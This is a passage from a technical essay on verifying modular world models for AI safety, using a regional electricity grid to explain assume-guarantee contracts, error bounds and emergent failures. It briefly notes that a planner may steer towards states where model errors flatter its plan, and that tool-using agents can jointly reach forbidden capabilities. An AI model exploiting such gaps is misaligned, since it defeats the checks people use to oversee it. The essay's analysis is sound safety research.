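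### When each module relies on the other

The price module creates a loop. Suppose the demand module guarantees that demand stays between 700 and 900 MW as long as the price stays between €50 and €90 per megawatt-hour. The price module guarantees that the price stays in its range as long as demand stays in its own. Each module's assumption is the other's guarantee. Abadi and Lamport acknowledge that it is circular to conclude from this that both quantities stay in range, and *A Logical View of Composition* describes the simple version of this inference rule as "not sound in general".

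Checking modules one at a time can fail if both respond instantly, with price depending on current demand and demand on the current price. A demand of 1,000 MW and a price of €200 would together break neither contract, because both contracts' assumptions would be false. The price is outside the range the demand module assumes, and the demand is outside the range the price module assumes.

A delay of one step removes the problem. Suppose each module's output depends only on inputs from earlier steps, and both quantities start in range. If either ever leaves its range, there must be a first time, say step 10. Both were in range through step 9, so both assumptions held. Any module whose output left its range at step 10 therefore broke its contract. If both modules have passed their own checks, neither quantity can leave its range.

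Abadi and Lamport's early formulation did not fully capture this order of events. Its contracts had the form "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee", which allows a module to break its guarantee first, as long as its environment breaks the assumption later. *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) replaced this with a stricter form, in which the guarantee must stay true for at least one step longer than the assumption. Capucci and Myers get the delay from the structure of a Moore machine. Its output depends only on its state, so an input can affect the output only after the next update.

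Contracts can therefore keep modules separate where the splitting procedure of Boyd and colleagues would merge them. It is difficult to find ranges that hold all the way round the loop, and there may be none if the loop gain, the factor by which the loop multiplies a disturbance on each trip round, is too high.

The delay must also exist in the real system. Electricity markets often set prices for one interval at a time, so a delay between demand and price is realistic. But when a power line disconnects, current shifts to other lines almost at once. Adding a delay of several minutes there to make the proof work would misrepresent the grid. Such closely linked quantities would be better placed in one module.

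Even with a delay, the circular argument works only for some kinds of guarantee. In an example from Abadi and Lamport's 1995 paper, two processes each keep copying the other's variable, and both variables start at 0. Each process guarantees that its variable will always be 0 if the other's is, and the circular argument correctly concludes that both stay at 0. Each process also guarantees that its variable will eventually be 1 if the other's eventually is. This guarantee is true as well, but the circular argument would wrongly conclude from it that both variables eventually become 1.

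A safety property, such as "always 0" or, on the grid, "no line is ever overloaded", can fail only at a particular moment. A liveness property, such as "eventually 1" or "demand and price eventually return to normal after a blackout", can fail without there being any first moment of failure. If each module guarantees a return to normal only once the other has returned, both can stay abnormal forever. The 1993 paper proves that guarantees can include liveness properties if all the assumptions are safety properties. The step-by-step rule of Capucci and Myers covers only safety properties, though they plan to extend it.

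### Contracts for differential equations

Engineers describe many parts of a grid with differential equations, which specify how fast each quantity changes. These models have no steps, and the usual question is whether the system settles down after a disturbance. Engineers usually prove that it does by finding a Lyapunov function φ, which is zero at the normal operating point and positive everywhere else. φ is like height in a valley whose bottom is the operating point, so if φ keeps falling, the system must be moving back towards that point. Engineers can use the equations to check that φ keeps falling without having to solve them.

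A module in a larger model also receives inputs that can push it away from normal. In a simplified form, the contract of Capucci and Myers becomes:

rate of change of φ ≤ α(input) − φ

Here α measures how strongly the input disturbs the module, and −φ is the damping, which pulls the module back more strongly the further it deviates from normal. The deviation visible at the output is guaranteed never to exceed φ. A module with this property, known as input-to-state stability, deviates only a limited amount under a limited input and returns to normal when the input stops.

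When two modules are connected, a deviation in one becomes an input to the other and offsets some of the damping. Capucci and Myers call the allowance for this the slack, λ. For the composite model, the inequality becomes:

rate of change of φ ≤ α(outside input) − (φ − λ(φ))

The stability proof holds only if enough damping remains after subtracting the slack. More precisely, φ − λ(φ) must start at zero and keep increasing without limit as φ grows. Slacks add up when people assemble a model in stages, so several connections that are harmless individually can together use up all the damping.

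Let *x* be the deviation of demand from normal and *y* the deviation of the price, in suitable units, and let *b* be the strength of the connection between them:

dx/dt = −x − by

dy/dt = −y + bx

A high price lowers demand, and high demand raises the price. Take x² as the Lyapunov function for demand and y² for the price. A little algebra shows that x² changes at a rate of at most b²y² − x², and y² at a rate of at most b²x² − y². Both modules therefore pass their own checks for any value of *b*. Adding the two inequalities gives the result for the composite model:

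rate of change of (x² + y²) ≤ b²(x² + y²) − (x² + y²)

If *b* is 0.5, the connection uses 25% of the damping and the composite model is provably stable. If *b* is 1.2, the connection uses 144% of the damping and the proof fails, even though both modules still pass their own checks.

A failed check doesn't prove that the model is unstable. This loop is stable for every value of *b*, because the price always pushes demand back towards normal and the two effects of the connection cancel exactly in the full calculation. The contracts miss this because they record the size of a deviation but not its direction. If higher prices raised demand instead, the same contracts would still be correct, but the loop would be unstable for *b* above 1. Contracts that included direction could distinguish the two cases, but reviewers would have more to check.

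### A guarantee is also a claim about reality

Suppose a verified program has a contract under which a sorting module guarantees a sorted list and a search module assumes one. A proof about the sorting code can settle whether the list is sorted, because that code does the sorting. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about things outside the program, such as what users type and whether the hardware works.

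Programmers can sometimes do without the inner contracts. If a computer can prove the whole program correct at once, nobody needs to know what each module guarantees. In a 1995 paper, Lamport and Abadi noted that splitting proofs had allowed automatic methods to replace some work done entirely by hand, but Lamport later described composition as "a way to make proofs harder" in *Composition*.

World models are different because a proof about the demand module covers only its predictions. Showing that real demand stays at or below 900 MW requires evidence about the region. The same is true of every other guarantee, so a model with 100 modules contains at least 100 claims about reality, most of them at connections between modules.

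Suppose many households buy air conditioners after the demand module's data were collected, and real demand reaches 1,000 MW on a 37 °C afternoon. The proofs for both modules and the wiring check still pass, and the composite model still provably has no overloads. But the busiest real line is carrying 200 MW, 10 MW over its limit.

The model in this example is valid, meaning it runs and passes mechanical checks, but it isn't faithful, because it doesn't match the situation it describes. *SysMoBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written models of real computer systems, tests validity and faithfulness separately. It first runs each model to look for errors, then checks whether recorded behaviour of the real system is possible in the model. Researchers can record more behaviour by running a computer system as often as they like, but they can't do this with a region's electricity customers.

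A module can satisfy its contract while being useless. Abadi and Lamport observe that a system that does nothing satisfies any safety property. A demand module that always predicts 0 MW meets the 900 MW guarantee. Someone would soon notice an ordinary program that does nothing, but in a world model this module would make almost every schedule look safe.

Contracts help with this problem because the composition rule applies to real mechanisms as well as to programs. Suppose real demand stays at or below 900 MW whenever the temperature is at most 38 °C, the real lines can carry 950 MW of demand, and the wiring includes every relevant connection. Then the real lines will not overload at those temperatures, even if the demand module's exact predictions are poor. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on whether each guarantee is true of the world, and an upper limit on demand is much easier to support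 with evidence than a precise forecast.

Operators can also keep testing the guarantees while the system runs. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, which derives a monitor from a verified model and proves the monitor correct. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) applies ModelPlex to robots. The monitor compares sensor readings and commands with the model, and if they don't fit, it triggers a fail-safe action such as stopping the robot.

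On the grid, a monitor could watch the quantities named in each contract. If demand passed 900 MW at 37 °C, the demand module's guarantee would be wrong, but at 40 °C the outer assumption would have failed and the module would not be at fault. The 50 MW margin between the demand module's guarantee and the power-line module's assumption would give the backup controller some time to act. The controller's task would be harder than that of the robot's monitor, because it can't stop the grid and has to reduce the load on the lines while still supplying the hospitals.

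## Does an error in one module stay small in the whole?

Reviewers will approve modules that are slightly wrong, because no description of household behaviour or an electricity market is exact. How much of a module's error reaches the composite model's predictions depends on how the modules are connected and how far ahead the model predicts. The same small error can fade within a few steps or grow until the prediction is useless.

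### Errors that add up

A common measure of error for a model that predicts probabilities is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap, over all events, between the model's probability and the real one. Suppose a module predicts a 0.03% chance that a power station breaks down in the next step, and the real chance is 0.04%. If the module predicts nothing else, its total variation distance from reality is 0.0001.

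Let εᵢ be the largest such distance for module *i* over one step, whatever the current state and the AI's action. Suppose also that the mechanisms act independently of one another once the current state is known. Then for any event in the next *T* steps, such as a hospital losing power:

gap between predicted and real probability ≤ T × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ)

This is because replacing one real-world mechanism with its module for one step changes the probability of any event by at most εᵢ. Replacing all *n* mechanisms at all *T* steps takes *n* × *T* such swaps, and in the worst case every change goes in the same direction.

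The sum over modules comes from the theory of factored decision processes, in which each part of the state depends on only a few other parts. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) gives the example of a production line where each machine responds only to its direct neighbours. Each machine's module has far fewer combinations of states to cover than a monolithic model of the line, so it is much easier to learn from data, but the modules' errors add up.

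This error bound is loose for safety guarantees. With 20 modules, an ε of 0.0001 each and 100 steps, it is 0.2, which is useless if public authorities allow a harm probability of 0.001. Lowering the bound to 0.001 requires an ε of 0.0000005 per module. Even then, the error bound equals the entire allowed probability, so the verifier could approve only schedules with no predicted risk.

Nobody could establish such a small ε from records alone. The same addition rule applies to tests, so *n* observations can distinguish a correct module from one with error ε only if *n* × ε is not small. For an ε of 0.0000005, that requires roughly two million observations, or 19 years of data at five-minute intervals, and the region's habits would have to stay the same throughout. Well-established physics can justify such a small ε for a module based on it, but not for the demand and price modules.

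A more careful calculation helps only a little. The sum over time steps is a form of the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on how AI agents explore. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof adds ε of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total has reached 1. They instead track the probability on which the model and reality still agree. At least a fraction 1 − ε of it survives each step, so at least (1 − ε)ᵗ remains after *t* steps, and the error is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. For the 20 modules, this lowers the bound from 0.2 to about 0.18. Over 1,000 steps it gives 0.86, where the simple sum gives an impossible 2.

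The (1 − ε)ⁿ formula of Dalrymple and colleagues has the same form, but their ε covers the whole world model, while module-level review produces a separate ε for each module. Someone has to combine these values. If each of 20 modules has an ε of 0.0001, the whole model's ε is about 0.002.

The lemma is usually stated for a total score in which later steps count less. Each step scores between 0 and 1, and a step's weight is γ times the weight of the step before, where γ is called the discount factor. If the model has the scores right and its one-step error is ε:

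error in total score ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

At a γ of 0.99, the highest possible total is 100, and an ε of 0.002 gives a bound of about 20. At a γ of 0.999, the highest total is 1,000, but the same ε gives a bound of almost 2,000. Lobel and Parr's version of the bound is about 17 in the first case and 666 in the second.

The bound can't be lowered in general, because one example reaches it. The example compares two processes, each with a good state and a bad state. In the first, both states last forever. In the second, the good state turns into the bad one with probability ε at each step. If the second process is the real grid and the bad state is a permanent blackout, then the first is a model that misses a small risk present at every step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that any improvement has to come from how developers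 train a simulator, not from better analysis of the gap.

One possible improvement is to require accuracy only where it matters. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that uses the average error over the states a policy visits in the model, instead of the worst error anywhere. A module could then be inaccurate in conditions that the AI's schedule never produces. But reviewers usually examine a module before the schedule exists, and a planner may steer towards states where the model's errors make its plan look better than it is.

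Contracts also help, because a module whose guarantee is certain to hold adds nothing to the sum.

### Errors that fade

The additive bound treats errors as if they never shrink, but in many systems the effect of an error fades over time. If demand was 10 MW above the prediction on Monday morning, this may make almost no difference by Thursday.

*Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 1998) showed how fast this forgetting happens. It studied programs that track partly observed systems, such as motorway traffic. Such a program keeps a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the situations the system might be in. An exact belief state is usually too large to store, so the program simplifies it at every step and adds a small error each time. Boyen and Koller asked whether these errors would accumulate.

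Whether an error stays small depends on the mixing rate, *m*. For any two current states, the overlap is the sum, over all possible next states, of the smaller of their two probabilities. The mixing rate is the smallest overlap between any pair. For example, if demand is high now, it has a 70% chance of being high at the next step and a 30% chance of being low. If demand is low now, those chances are 40% and 60%. The smaller probabilities are 40% for high and 30% for low, so *m* is 0.7.

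Boyen and Koller proved that each step shrinks the gap between two belief states to at most 1 − *m* of its previous size, or 30% here. They measured the gap by relative entropy, which expresses how much a forecaster loses by using the wrong distribution. New observations don't widen the gap on average. If each simplification adds an error of at most ε, the expected total is at most:

ε + (1 − m)ε + (1 − m)²ε + … = ε / m

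This limit holds however long the program runs. In tests on models of a water purification plant and of motorway traffic, simplified tracking was orders of magnitude faster than exact tracking and only slightly less accurate.

This theorem assumes that the transition rules are correct and only the belief state contains errors, whereas a wrong module makes the rules themselves wrong. *Error bounds for Approximations of Markov chains used in Bayesian Sampling* (2017) covers that case. The error bound is again the one-step error divided by the rate of forgetting, provided both use the same measure of distance. Total variation distance can be used for both, since it also shrinks to at most 1 − *m* of its size at each step. If the 20 modules have a joint one-step error of 0.002 and the composite model has a mixing rate *m* of 0.1, the predicted distribution of states is off by at most 0.02, even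 after 100,000 steps.

This result applies only to the state at one moment. It can limit the error in the probability that a hospital is without power at six o'clock tomorrow, but the grid's specification limits the probability that a hospital loses power at *any* time in the next day. To express that probability, the state must include a permanent record of whether a loss has occurred. A state that records a loss never converges with one that doesn't, so the mixing rate is zero and the additive bound applies again.

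Forgetting also requires randomness. If two states in a deterministic model lead to different next states, their next-state distributions do not overlap, so the model's mixing rate is also zero. The limit on tracking error holds only on average over possible observations, so the error can be large for a while after a very unlikely series of readings, which may be when safety matters most.

The influence of past states can also fade far more slowly in a composite model than in its modules. Boyen and Koller consider *N* independent on-off variables, each of which flips with probability δ per step. Each variable alone has a mixing rate of 2δ, but the rate for all *N* together is at most (4δ)^(N/2). With 20 variables and a δ of 0.05, the rate is 0.1 for each variable and at most about one ten-millionth for the whole. The rate is so low because a state with every variable off and a state with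 every variable on can reach the same next state only if about half the variables flip in each.

Their partial remedy is to have the program's simplified belief state treat the subprocesses as independent. If the subprocesses don't influence one another, errors in the whole then fade as fast as they do in the slowest subprocess. If they do, the guaranteed rate becomes (*m*/*r*)^*q*, where *m* is the slowest subprocess's rate and each subprocess depends on at most *r* others and influences at most *q* others. When *m* is 0.5 and both *r* and *q* are 2, the guaranteed rate is about 0.06, so the errors can build up to 16 times ε. If each subprocess influences four others instead, they can build up to 256 times ε. Outgoing connections raise the limit this much because a quantity that affects many others leaves traces in all of them. On the grid, for example, temperature affects demand, power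 lines and power stations.

Choosing modules therefore involves a trade-off. Small subprocesses tend to forget quickly, but splitting two closely related quantities between them makes the independence assumption less accurate and raises ε.

### Errors that grow

Total variation distance measures how often a prediction is wrong, but not by how much. A deterministic module that is always 10 MW too high has a distance of 1 from reality, the maximum, so the additive bound is not useful here. For small constant errors like this, engineers track the size of the error as it passes through the connected modules.

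In the grid model, the size can grow because demand and price form a loop. Suppose the modules add a fresh error of up to 10 MW to predicted demand each time round, and the loop gain is *g*. The old error returns multiplied by *g*, so the total is at most 10 + 10|g| + 10|g|² and so on. If |g| is below 1, this sum never exceeds 10 / (1 − |g|). In the worst case:

| Loop gain | Error after 25 rounds | Upper limit |
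|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 MW | 20 MW |
| 0.9 | 93 MW | 100 MW |
| 1.0 | 250 MW | None |
| 1.1 | 983 MW | None |

The last error is larger than the region's entire demand. In practice the error would stop growing when demand or price reached a physical or legal limit, but by then the prediction would be useless.

The formula uses |g| because a negative gain can amplify errors as much as a positive one. In this market, high demand raises the price and a high price lowers demand, so *g* is negative. With a gain of −0.5, a constant overestimate of 10 MW partly corrects itself and settles at about 7 MW. But if fresh errors of 10 MW alternate between too high and too low, they reinforce one another, and the size of the total error approaches 20 MW.

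The loop gain is the product of one number from each module. Suppose demand falls by 5 MW for every extra euro on the price, and the price rises by €0.10 for every extra megawatt of demand. The size of the gain is then 5 × 0.10 = 0.5. If demand fell by 9 MW per euro instead, it would be 0.9. An expert on consumption could find either 5 or 9 MW plausible and would have no reason to prefer one, because the figure becomes dangerous only in combination with the economist's estimate of how the price responds to demand.

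Small errors in these two figures can also change whether the whole loop is stable. If the gain is 0.9 in the model, but both real responses are 6% stronger than the modules predict, the real gain is 0.9 × 1.06 × 1.06, or about 1.01. A disturbance that dies away in the model would then keep growing in the real market. With a modelled gain of 0.5, the same two errors would raise the real gain only to about 0.56, and disturbances would still die away.

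The general result is the small-gain theorem, which the control theorist George Zames published in 1966. Let *a* be the most by which the demand module multiplies an error in the price, and *b* the most by which the price module multiplies an error in demand. If the modules add fresh errors of up to *d* and *p* of their own, and if *ab* is below 1:

error in demand ≤ (d + ap) / (1 − ab)

If *a* is 5 MW per euro, *b* is €0.10 per megawatt, the fresh demand error is 10 MW and the fresh price error is €1, the limit is (10 + 5) / 0.5 = 30 MW. The theorem also applies to nonlinear modules, as long as *a* and *b* hold over the full input range. Like Capucci and Myers's damping check, it can reject a stable loop.

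Checking each loop separately isn't enough either. Suppose demand also forms a loop with a module for battery charging. If both loops have a gain of 0.6 and their effects on demand reinforce each other, an error in demand returns multiplied by 1.2. For larger models, engineers put all the gains in a matrix and check that its spectral radius is below 1. The spectral radius measures how strongly an error can be amplified by repeated passes through the connected modules. Module-level review could supply the matrix entries if each interface had to include how strongly the module's outputs respond to its inputs, but someone would still have to calculate the spectral radius for the whole model.

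### Parts that look independent for a while

Weak connections are harder to notice than loops. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, called systems with weakly connected parts nearly decomposable. Their parts behave almost independently in the short run and affect one another in the long run only through totals or averages.

Simon's example was a building where temperatures even out quickly inside each room but slowly between rooms, because the walls between rooms insulate well. Suppose one room is at 20 °C and its neighbour at 10 °C, and the difference shrinks by 1% an hour. A model that leaves out heat flow between the rooms is wrong by 0.05 °C per room after one hour, which an ordinary thermometer would miss. After 300 hours it is wrong by almost 5 °C per room, because the two rooms are by then at nearly the same temperature.

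A reviewer with a week of data could therefore be right to treat two parts of the grid as independent for tomorrow's schedule, even though the same assumption would be wrong for a ten-year plan. High prices this month barely change the number of solar panels on roofs next month, but several years of high prices could change it a great deal. Simon's second property helps somewhat, because an interface for long-term effects may need only a long-run average, such as the mean price over a year.

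*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that when a modeller drops weak dependences between parts, the resulting error in decisions has a floor that no amount of extra data can remove. The bound on this floor contains the factor 1 / (1 − γ)², where γ is again the discount factor. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases this factor a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000, while the highest possible score rises only tenfold. A dependence that is negligible for short plans can therefore be the main source of error for long ones. A module's approval should state the planning period it covers, and operators shouldn't rely on that approval for longer plans.

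### Ways of joining that are safe

Computer scientists have also asked which methods of joining parts keep errors small whatever the parts are. They use the bisimulation metric, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how differently two processes behave. The distance is 0 if no outside observer could tell the processes apart, and 1 if one can immediately do something the other can't. Otherwise, each step of one process is matched with a step of the other, and the distance depends on how far apart the resulting probabilities are.

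Gebler, Larsen and Tini (2016), in *Compositional bisimulation metric reasoning with Probabilistic Process Calculi*, worked out the largest possible distance for many ways of joining processes. Suppose two modules are at distances *x* and *y* from the mechanisms they describe. If differences at later steps count as much as differences now, the results include these:

| How the modules are joined | Largest distance of the whole | Example |
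|---|---|---|
| Only one of them runs | The larger of x and y | 0.01 and 0.02 give 0.02 |
| One after the other, or in parallel | x + y − xy | 0.01 and 0.02 give 0.0298 |
| One module repeated n times | 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ | 0.01 repeated 100 times gives 0.63 |
| One module repeated forever | 1, unless x is 0 | 0.01 gives 1 |

Of these ways to combine modules, only a choice between them never enlarges an error. If a composite model uses one demand module for summer and another for winter, its error is no larger than the larger of the two modules' errors. Running modules in sequence or in parallel gives at most the sum of their errors. Repeating a module endlessly turns any error, however small, into the largest possible one, because the difference between the module and the process it models is certain to show eventually. Gebler and colleagues proved that the limits for choice, sequence and parallel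 running cannot be lowered, because some processes reach them.

Discounting later steps limits the error caused by repetition. If each step counts 99% as much as the one before, an error of 0.01 repeated forever gives an overall error of at most 0.5. At 90%, the overall error is at most 0.09. Errors grow with the number of copies of a part that are used. *Fixed-point Characterization of Compositionality Properties of Probabilistic Processes Combinators* (2014) turns this principle into a test that limits how often a process may be replicated as the system runs.

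Designers can also use the formulas in reverse to work out how accurate each part must be to achieve the overall accuracy they need, as Gebler and colleagues did for a network protocol. But the metric doesn't weight differences in behaviour by their practical importance. If a model reports exact loads, an error of 1 MW can count as much as one of 1,000 MW, so designers also need to calculate loop gains.

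Someone also has to measure the distances *x* and *y*. Delgrange (2026) writes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that current methods for learned world models overestimate the error to be safe, and often assume that the data will keep coming from the same situations. His example is a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor. It finds a rarely used shortcut that looks safe in its model, but the model has no data on the forklifts there. He proposes updating the error estimates as the robot moves and marking such routes as uncertified.

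### Errors that cancel

All these limits describe the worst case, in which errors reinforce one another. Errors can also cancel, and then correcting one module makes the composite model worse.

Suppose real demand is 900 MW and the busiest power line carries 20% of it, or 180 MW. The demand module predicts 950 MW, which is 50 MW too high. If someone fits the power-line module to recorded line loads using these predictions, the fitted share for that line is about 19%, and the composite model predicts the correct 180 MW. A reviewer then corrects the fault in the demand module. On a day when demand reaches 1,000 MW, the line carries 200 MW, which is 10 MW above its limit. The corrected model predicts just under 190 MW and reports the line as safe, whereas the old model would have predicted 199 MW and reported an overload.

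*VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) reports this effect in world models written as programs. A language model writes the programs, which describe how objects move, and an optimiser fits their constants to recorded motion. In one task, PushT, a small disc must push a T-shaped block into a target position. The world model needs one law for how the disc responds to commands and another for what happens when it touches the block.

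In one set of runs, the language model worked with hand-written pieces of contact physics, and a planner using the resulting programs succeeded in 80% of attempts on average. All these programs had the wrong law for the disc, but the optimiser had compensated by distorting the constants for contact. Across the runs, friction drifted from 0.9 to −0.13, although negative friction is physically impossible, and the block's mass shrank to 0.0003. When the researchers corrected only the law for the disc, success fell to 52%. It rose to 88% when they also supplied a hand-written program for contact.

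This is consistent with the additive bound, because correcting the disc lowered the largest error the model could have had, even though it raised the model's actual error.

The case supports module-level review, because a physicist reading only the contact module would have objected to negative friction at once, while a test of the composite model would have shown a respectable 80%. But it weakens the claim that a revised module needs only one new review. Anyone who fitted the other modules together with the faulty one has to refit those modules and retest the composite model before using the correction.

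A safer method is to fit each module to data in which its mechanism acts alone. Bai and Xiong identified the law for the disc from moments when the block was not moving, and recovered the simulator's constants exactly. They then combined this law with a contact program that the language model had written and that had passed nine physics tests. Adding the law to this program raised average success from 83% to 92%. The correct law for the disc had lowered success by 28 points when it was combined with the distorted contact module.

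Electricity markets rarely produce such clean data, because price and demand constantly change together. To isolate how demand responds to price, a supplier might have to charge randomly chosen customers different prices. Climate modellers, who can't run experiments on the planet, face the same difficulty when they tune several parts of a model to one historical record.

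## Why can the whole have properties that no module shows?

Even if every module is exactly right and the wiring records every connection, the composite model can behave in ways that nobody could predict from the modules' interfaces.

Take two modules that describe how failures spread through the region. Module A covers the electricity supply, and module B covers communications. An arrow means that if the first thing fails, the second fails too:

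- Module A contains a→b, because substation a powers phone mast b, and c→d, because switch c feeds data centre d.
- Module B contains b→c, because switch c opens when it loses its signal from mast b, and d→z, because the ambulance dispatch system z runs in data centre d.

Points b, c and d appear in both modules. Suppose each interface contains a short summary. Module A's summary lists the shared points that fail if a fails, and within A that is only b. Module B's summary lists the shared points whose failure makes z fail, and within B that is only d. Since b and d are different points, someone who compares the summaries will conclude that a failure at a can't reach z.

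The conclusion is wrong even though both summaries are correct. The joined network contains the path a→b→c→d→z, so if the substation fails, ambulance dispatch fails too. The path runs from A to B, back to A, and then to B again. The summaries cover only paths that cross from A to B once, so they leave out the two middle links, b→c and c→d.

### What a summary conceals

Elie Adam developed a general theory of such surprises in a 2017 doctoral thesis. Adam and Dahleh (2019), in *On the mathematical structure of cascade effects and emergent phenomena*, call them generative effects and define them with one inequality:

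Φ(s ∨ t) ≠ Φ(s) ∨ Φ(t)

Here s and t are two systems, and ∨ means joining them. Φ, which Adam and Dahleh call a veil, keeps the part of a system that people choose to observe and hides the rest. The left side applies Φ after the systems are joined, while the right side applies Φ to each system and then joins the results. A generative effect occurs whenever the two sides differ.

Contagion is a simple example. One system consists of the rule "if person 1 is infected, person 2 becomes infected", and the other of the fact "person 1 is infected". Each system's summary lists who ends up infected. The first list is empty and the second contains only person 1, so combining them gives only person 1. But when the systems themselves are joined, the rule applies and both people end up infected. The summaries miss the second infection because they leave out the rule, which has no effect in the first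 system alone.

A veil that conceals nothing produces no generative effects. A veil that conceals everything also produces none, because nothing is left to observe. *Generativity and Interactional Effects* (Adam and Dahleh, 2019) concludes that these effects depend on what people choose to observe and are not intrinsic to a system. The path from a to z is therefore emergent only relative to the short summaries, and a different interface could make it plainly visible.

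*Obstructions to Compositionality* (Puca, Hadzihasanovic and colleagues, 2023) describes the same failure in terms of category theory, using a network almost identical to this one. Its central concept is a functor, which here is a rule that assigns a description to every system. The functor is "strong" if joining the descriptions of the parts always gives the description of the whole, and "lax" if the joined descriptions are always true of the whole but may leave something out. Reachability is lax because every path we can infer from the two summaries exists in the whole, but the whole may contain more paths.

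A missing path matters more when the paths are routes along which failures spread, because it makes the grid look safer than it is. If they were routes for restoring power after a blackout, a missing path would only make operators too cautious.

Besides asking whether a description composes, Puca and colleagues treat each missing piece as an obstruction and examine which changes to a part remove it. In their network, merging two of the shared points in the first part removes the only obstruction. The equivalent here is for module A to treat the mast and the data centre as a single communications site. A's summary would then show that a failure at a reaches the whole site, including d, and the danger to z would be visible. But merging can cause false alarms, because the merged version would show the same danger even if the link b→c didn't exist. *Failures of Compositionality* (Bumpus, Capucci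 and colleagues, 2024) measures how far a description is from composing. For the descriptions it studies, the measure is zero exactly when local information that agrees can always be combined into information about the whole.

### A richer interface and its price

Any path from a to z through the joined network consists of stretches that each lie inside one module. Each stretch starts and ends at a shared point or at one of the endpoints, a and z. If the modules' interfaces list all these stretches, no path from a to z can come as a surprise. Module A's interface would list a→b and c→d, module B's would list b→c and d→z, and a simple program could link them into the path from a to z.

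Using the full table makes the interface larger. With *k* shared points, each short summary has *k* yes-or-no entries. The full table has *k* entries for the outside point and *k*(*k* − 1) for the ordered pairs of shared points, or *k*² in total. That is 9 entries instead of 3 in this example, and 10,000 instead of 100 for modules that share 100 points. A computer can easily produce and combine such tables, but few reviewers would read one closely. The table also exposes more of the module's internal structure, so more revisions will change it and force someone to recheck the whole.

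Safety systems make the problem much harder because they rely on backups. Suppose switch c opens only if mast b and a backup radio both fail. A table of pairs can't express this, so the interface has to record what follows from every *set* of failed points. There are 2^*k* sets for *k* points, which is about a million for 20 points and about 10³⁰ for 100. Many modules would need far fewer entries, since they could list only the smallest sets that cause each failure, but in the worst case even that list grows exponentially.

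*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) studies such "and" conditions in AI agents that use software tools. Two agents that can't reach a forbidden capability separately may reach it together if it requires one capability from each. Of 900 records of multi-step tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several other steps at once. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) reduces the proof to a single rule, "p and q together give r". One agent has p, the other has q, and neither can reach r alone.

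Spera also proves that this failure can't occur when every step has only one prerequisite. The proof assumes that agents bring different starting capabilities to one fixed set of rules. Modules A and B each bring some of the rules, so the proof doesn't apply to the path from a to z, even though each of its links has a single cause. Removing all the "and" conditions from a world model would therefore not make short summaries reliable.

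### Why safety survives and secrecy may not

The contract rule avoids the mistake in the short summaries by making the missing information an explicit assumption. Module A can guarantee that data centre d keeps running when substation a fails only on the assumption that switch c stays closed. Module B can guarantee that the switch stays closed only on the assumption that mast b works, but the mast has lost its power. The wiring check therefore fails, and someone has to investigate the cause.

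When the wiring check passes, a safety property such as "no line is ever overloaded" holds in the whole. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on the tools that AI agents use, gives conditions for combining guarantees this way. The state of the whole must consist of the modules' separate states, and every operation must split into operations on individual modules. A control routine that can't be split needs a separate argument about the full state. An emergency program that reads every module of the grid and decides which districts to disconnect might be such a routine.

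According to *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), composing the modules' contracts gives the strongest contract that any system built from modules that meet their contracts is guaranteed to satisfy. If that contract doesn't imply a property of the composite model, then by definition the modules' contracts alone can't establish it.

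Some properties can fail in the whole even when every module has them. Suppose a specification requires that public figures for the load on each power line not reveal when a military base is active. Computer scientists have studied such requirements since the 1980s. The basic one, noninterference, is that secret inputs have no effect on what a public observer can see. In *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property*, McCullough (1987) showed that two systems that keep their secrets when run alone can leak them when connected.

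*Multilevel Security*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, gives an example of an encryption device that leaks a secret when one of its outputs is connected to one of its inputs. In a simple version, the device takes two secret bits, s and r, and draws a random bit p. It publishes 0 if s + r + p is even and 1 if it is odd, and sends p through a secret channel so that the intended recipient can decode the message. An outsider who sees only the published bit learns nothing about s or r, because p makes 0 and 1 equally likely whatever the secrets are. If someone connects the secret channel back to the second input, r always equals p. The sum is then s + 2p, which is even when s is 0 and odd when s is 1, so the device publishes s.

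UC Davis' *Lecture 13, April 27* (2026) describes two systems, cat and dog. Each exchanges secret messages, counts them, and then publishes whether the count is odd or even. Alone, either system can publish either answer whatever secret messages it has received, so an observer learns nothing about those messages from its answer. When the two are connected and messages arrive instantly, each message between them adds one to both counts. If the published answers differ, a public observer who compares them can work out that cat must have received a secret message from outside.

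Connecting modules removes some of their possible runs, where a run is one complete history of inputs and outputs. Before the connection, the encryption device's second input could be anything, and afterwards only the runs in which it equals p remain. Removing runs preserves any safety property, because every remaining run was already safe, but it can break secrecy, because a secret is hidden only as long as some other possible run with a different secret would have looked the same to the public.

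McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* shows that secrecy is a property of a system's whole set of possible runs, not of any single run. A system in which every run is possible leaks nothing. If the only runs left are those in which the public output copies the secret input, the system leaks everything, although each of those runs was possible before. Abadi and Lamport's Composition Principle covers only properties of single runs, so it doesn't apply to secrecy. For the same reason, a safety specification that only sorts individual outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable can't express a secrecy requirement.

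One solution is to require a stronger property of each module. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes such a property, restrictiveness, which the whole system has if every module has it. Roughly, a restrictive system responds to a public input in the same way whether or not a secret input came just before it. The dog system doesn't do this. If its first input is the public signal to stop counting, it always publishes 0, but if a secret message came first, it may publish 0 or 1. Reviewers who checked for restrictiveness would therefore reject dog before anyone connected it to cat.

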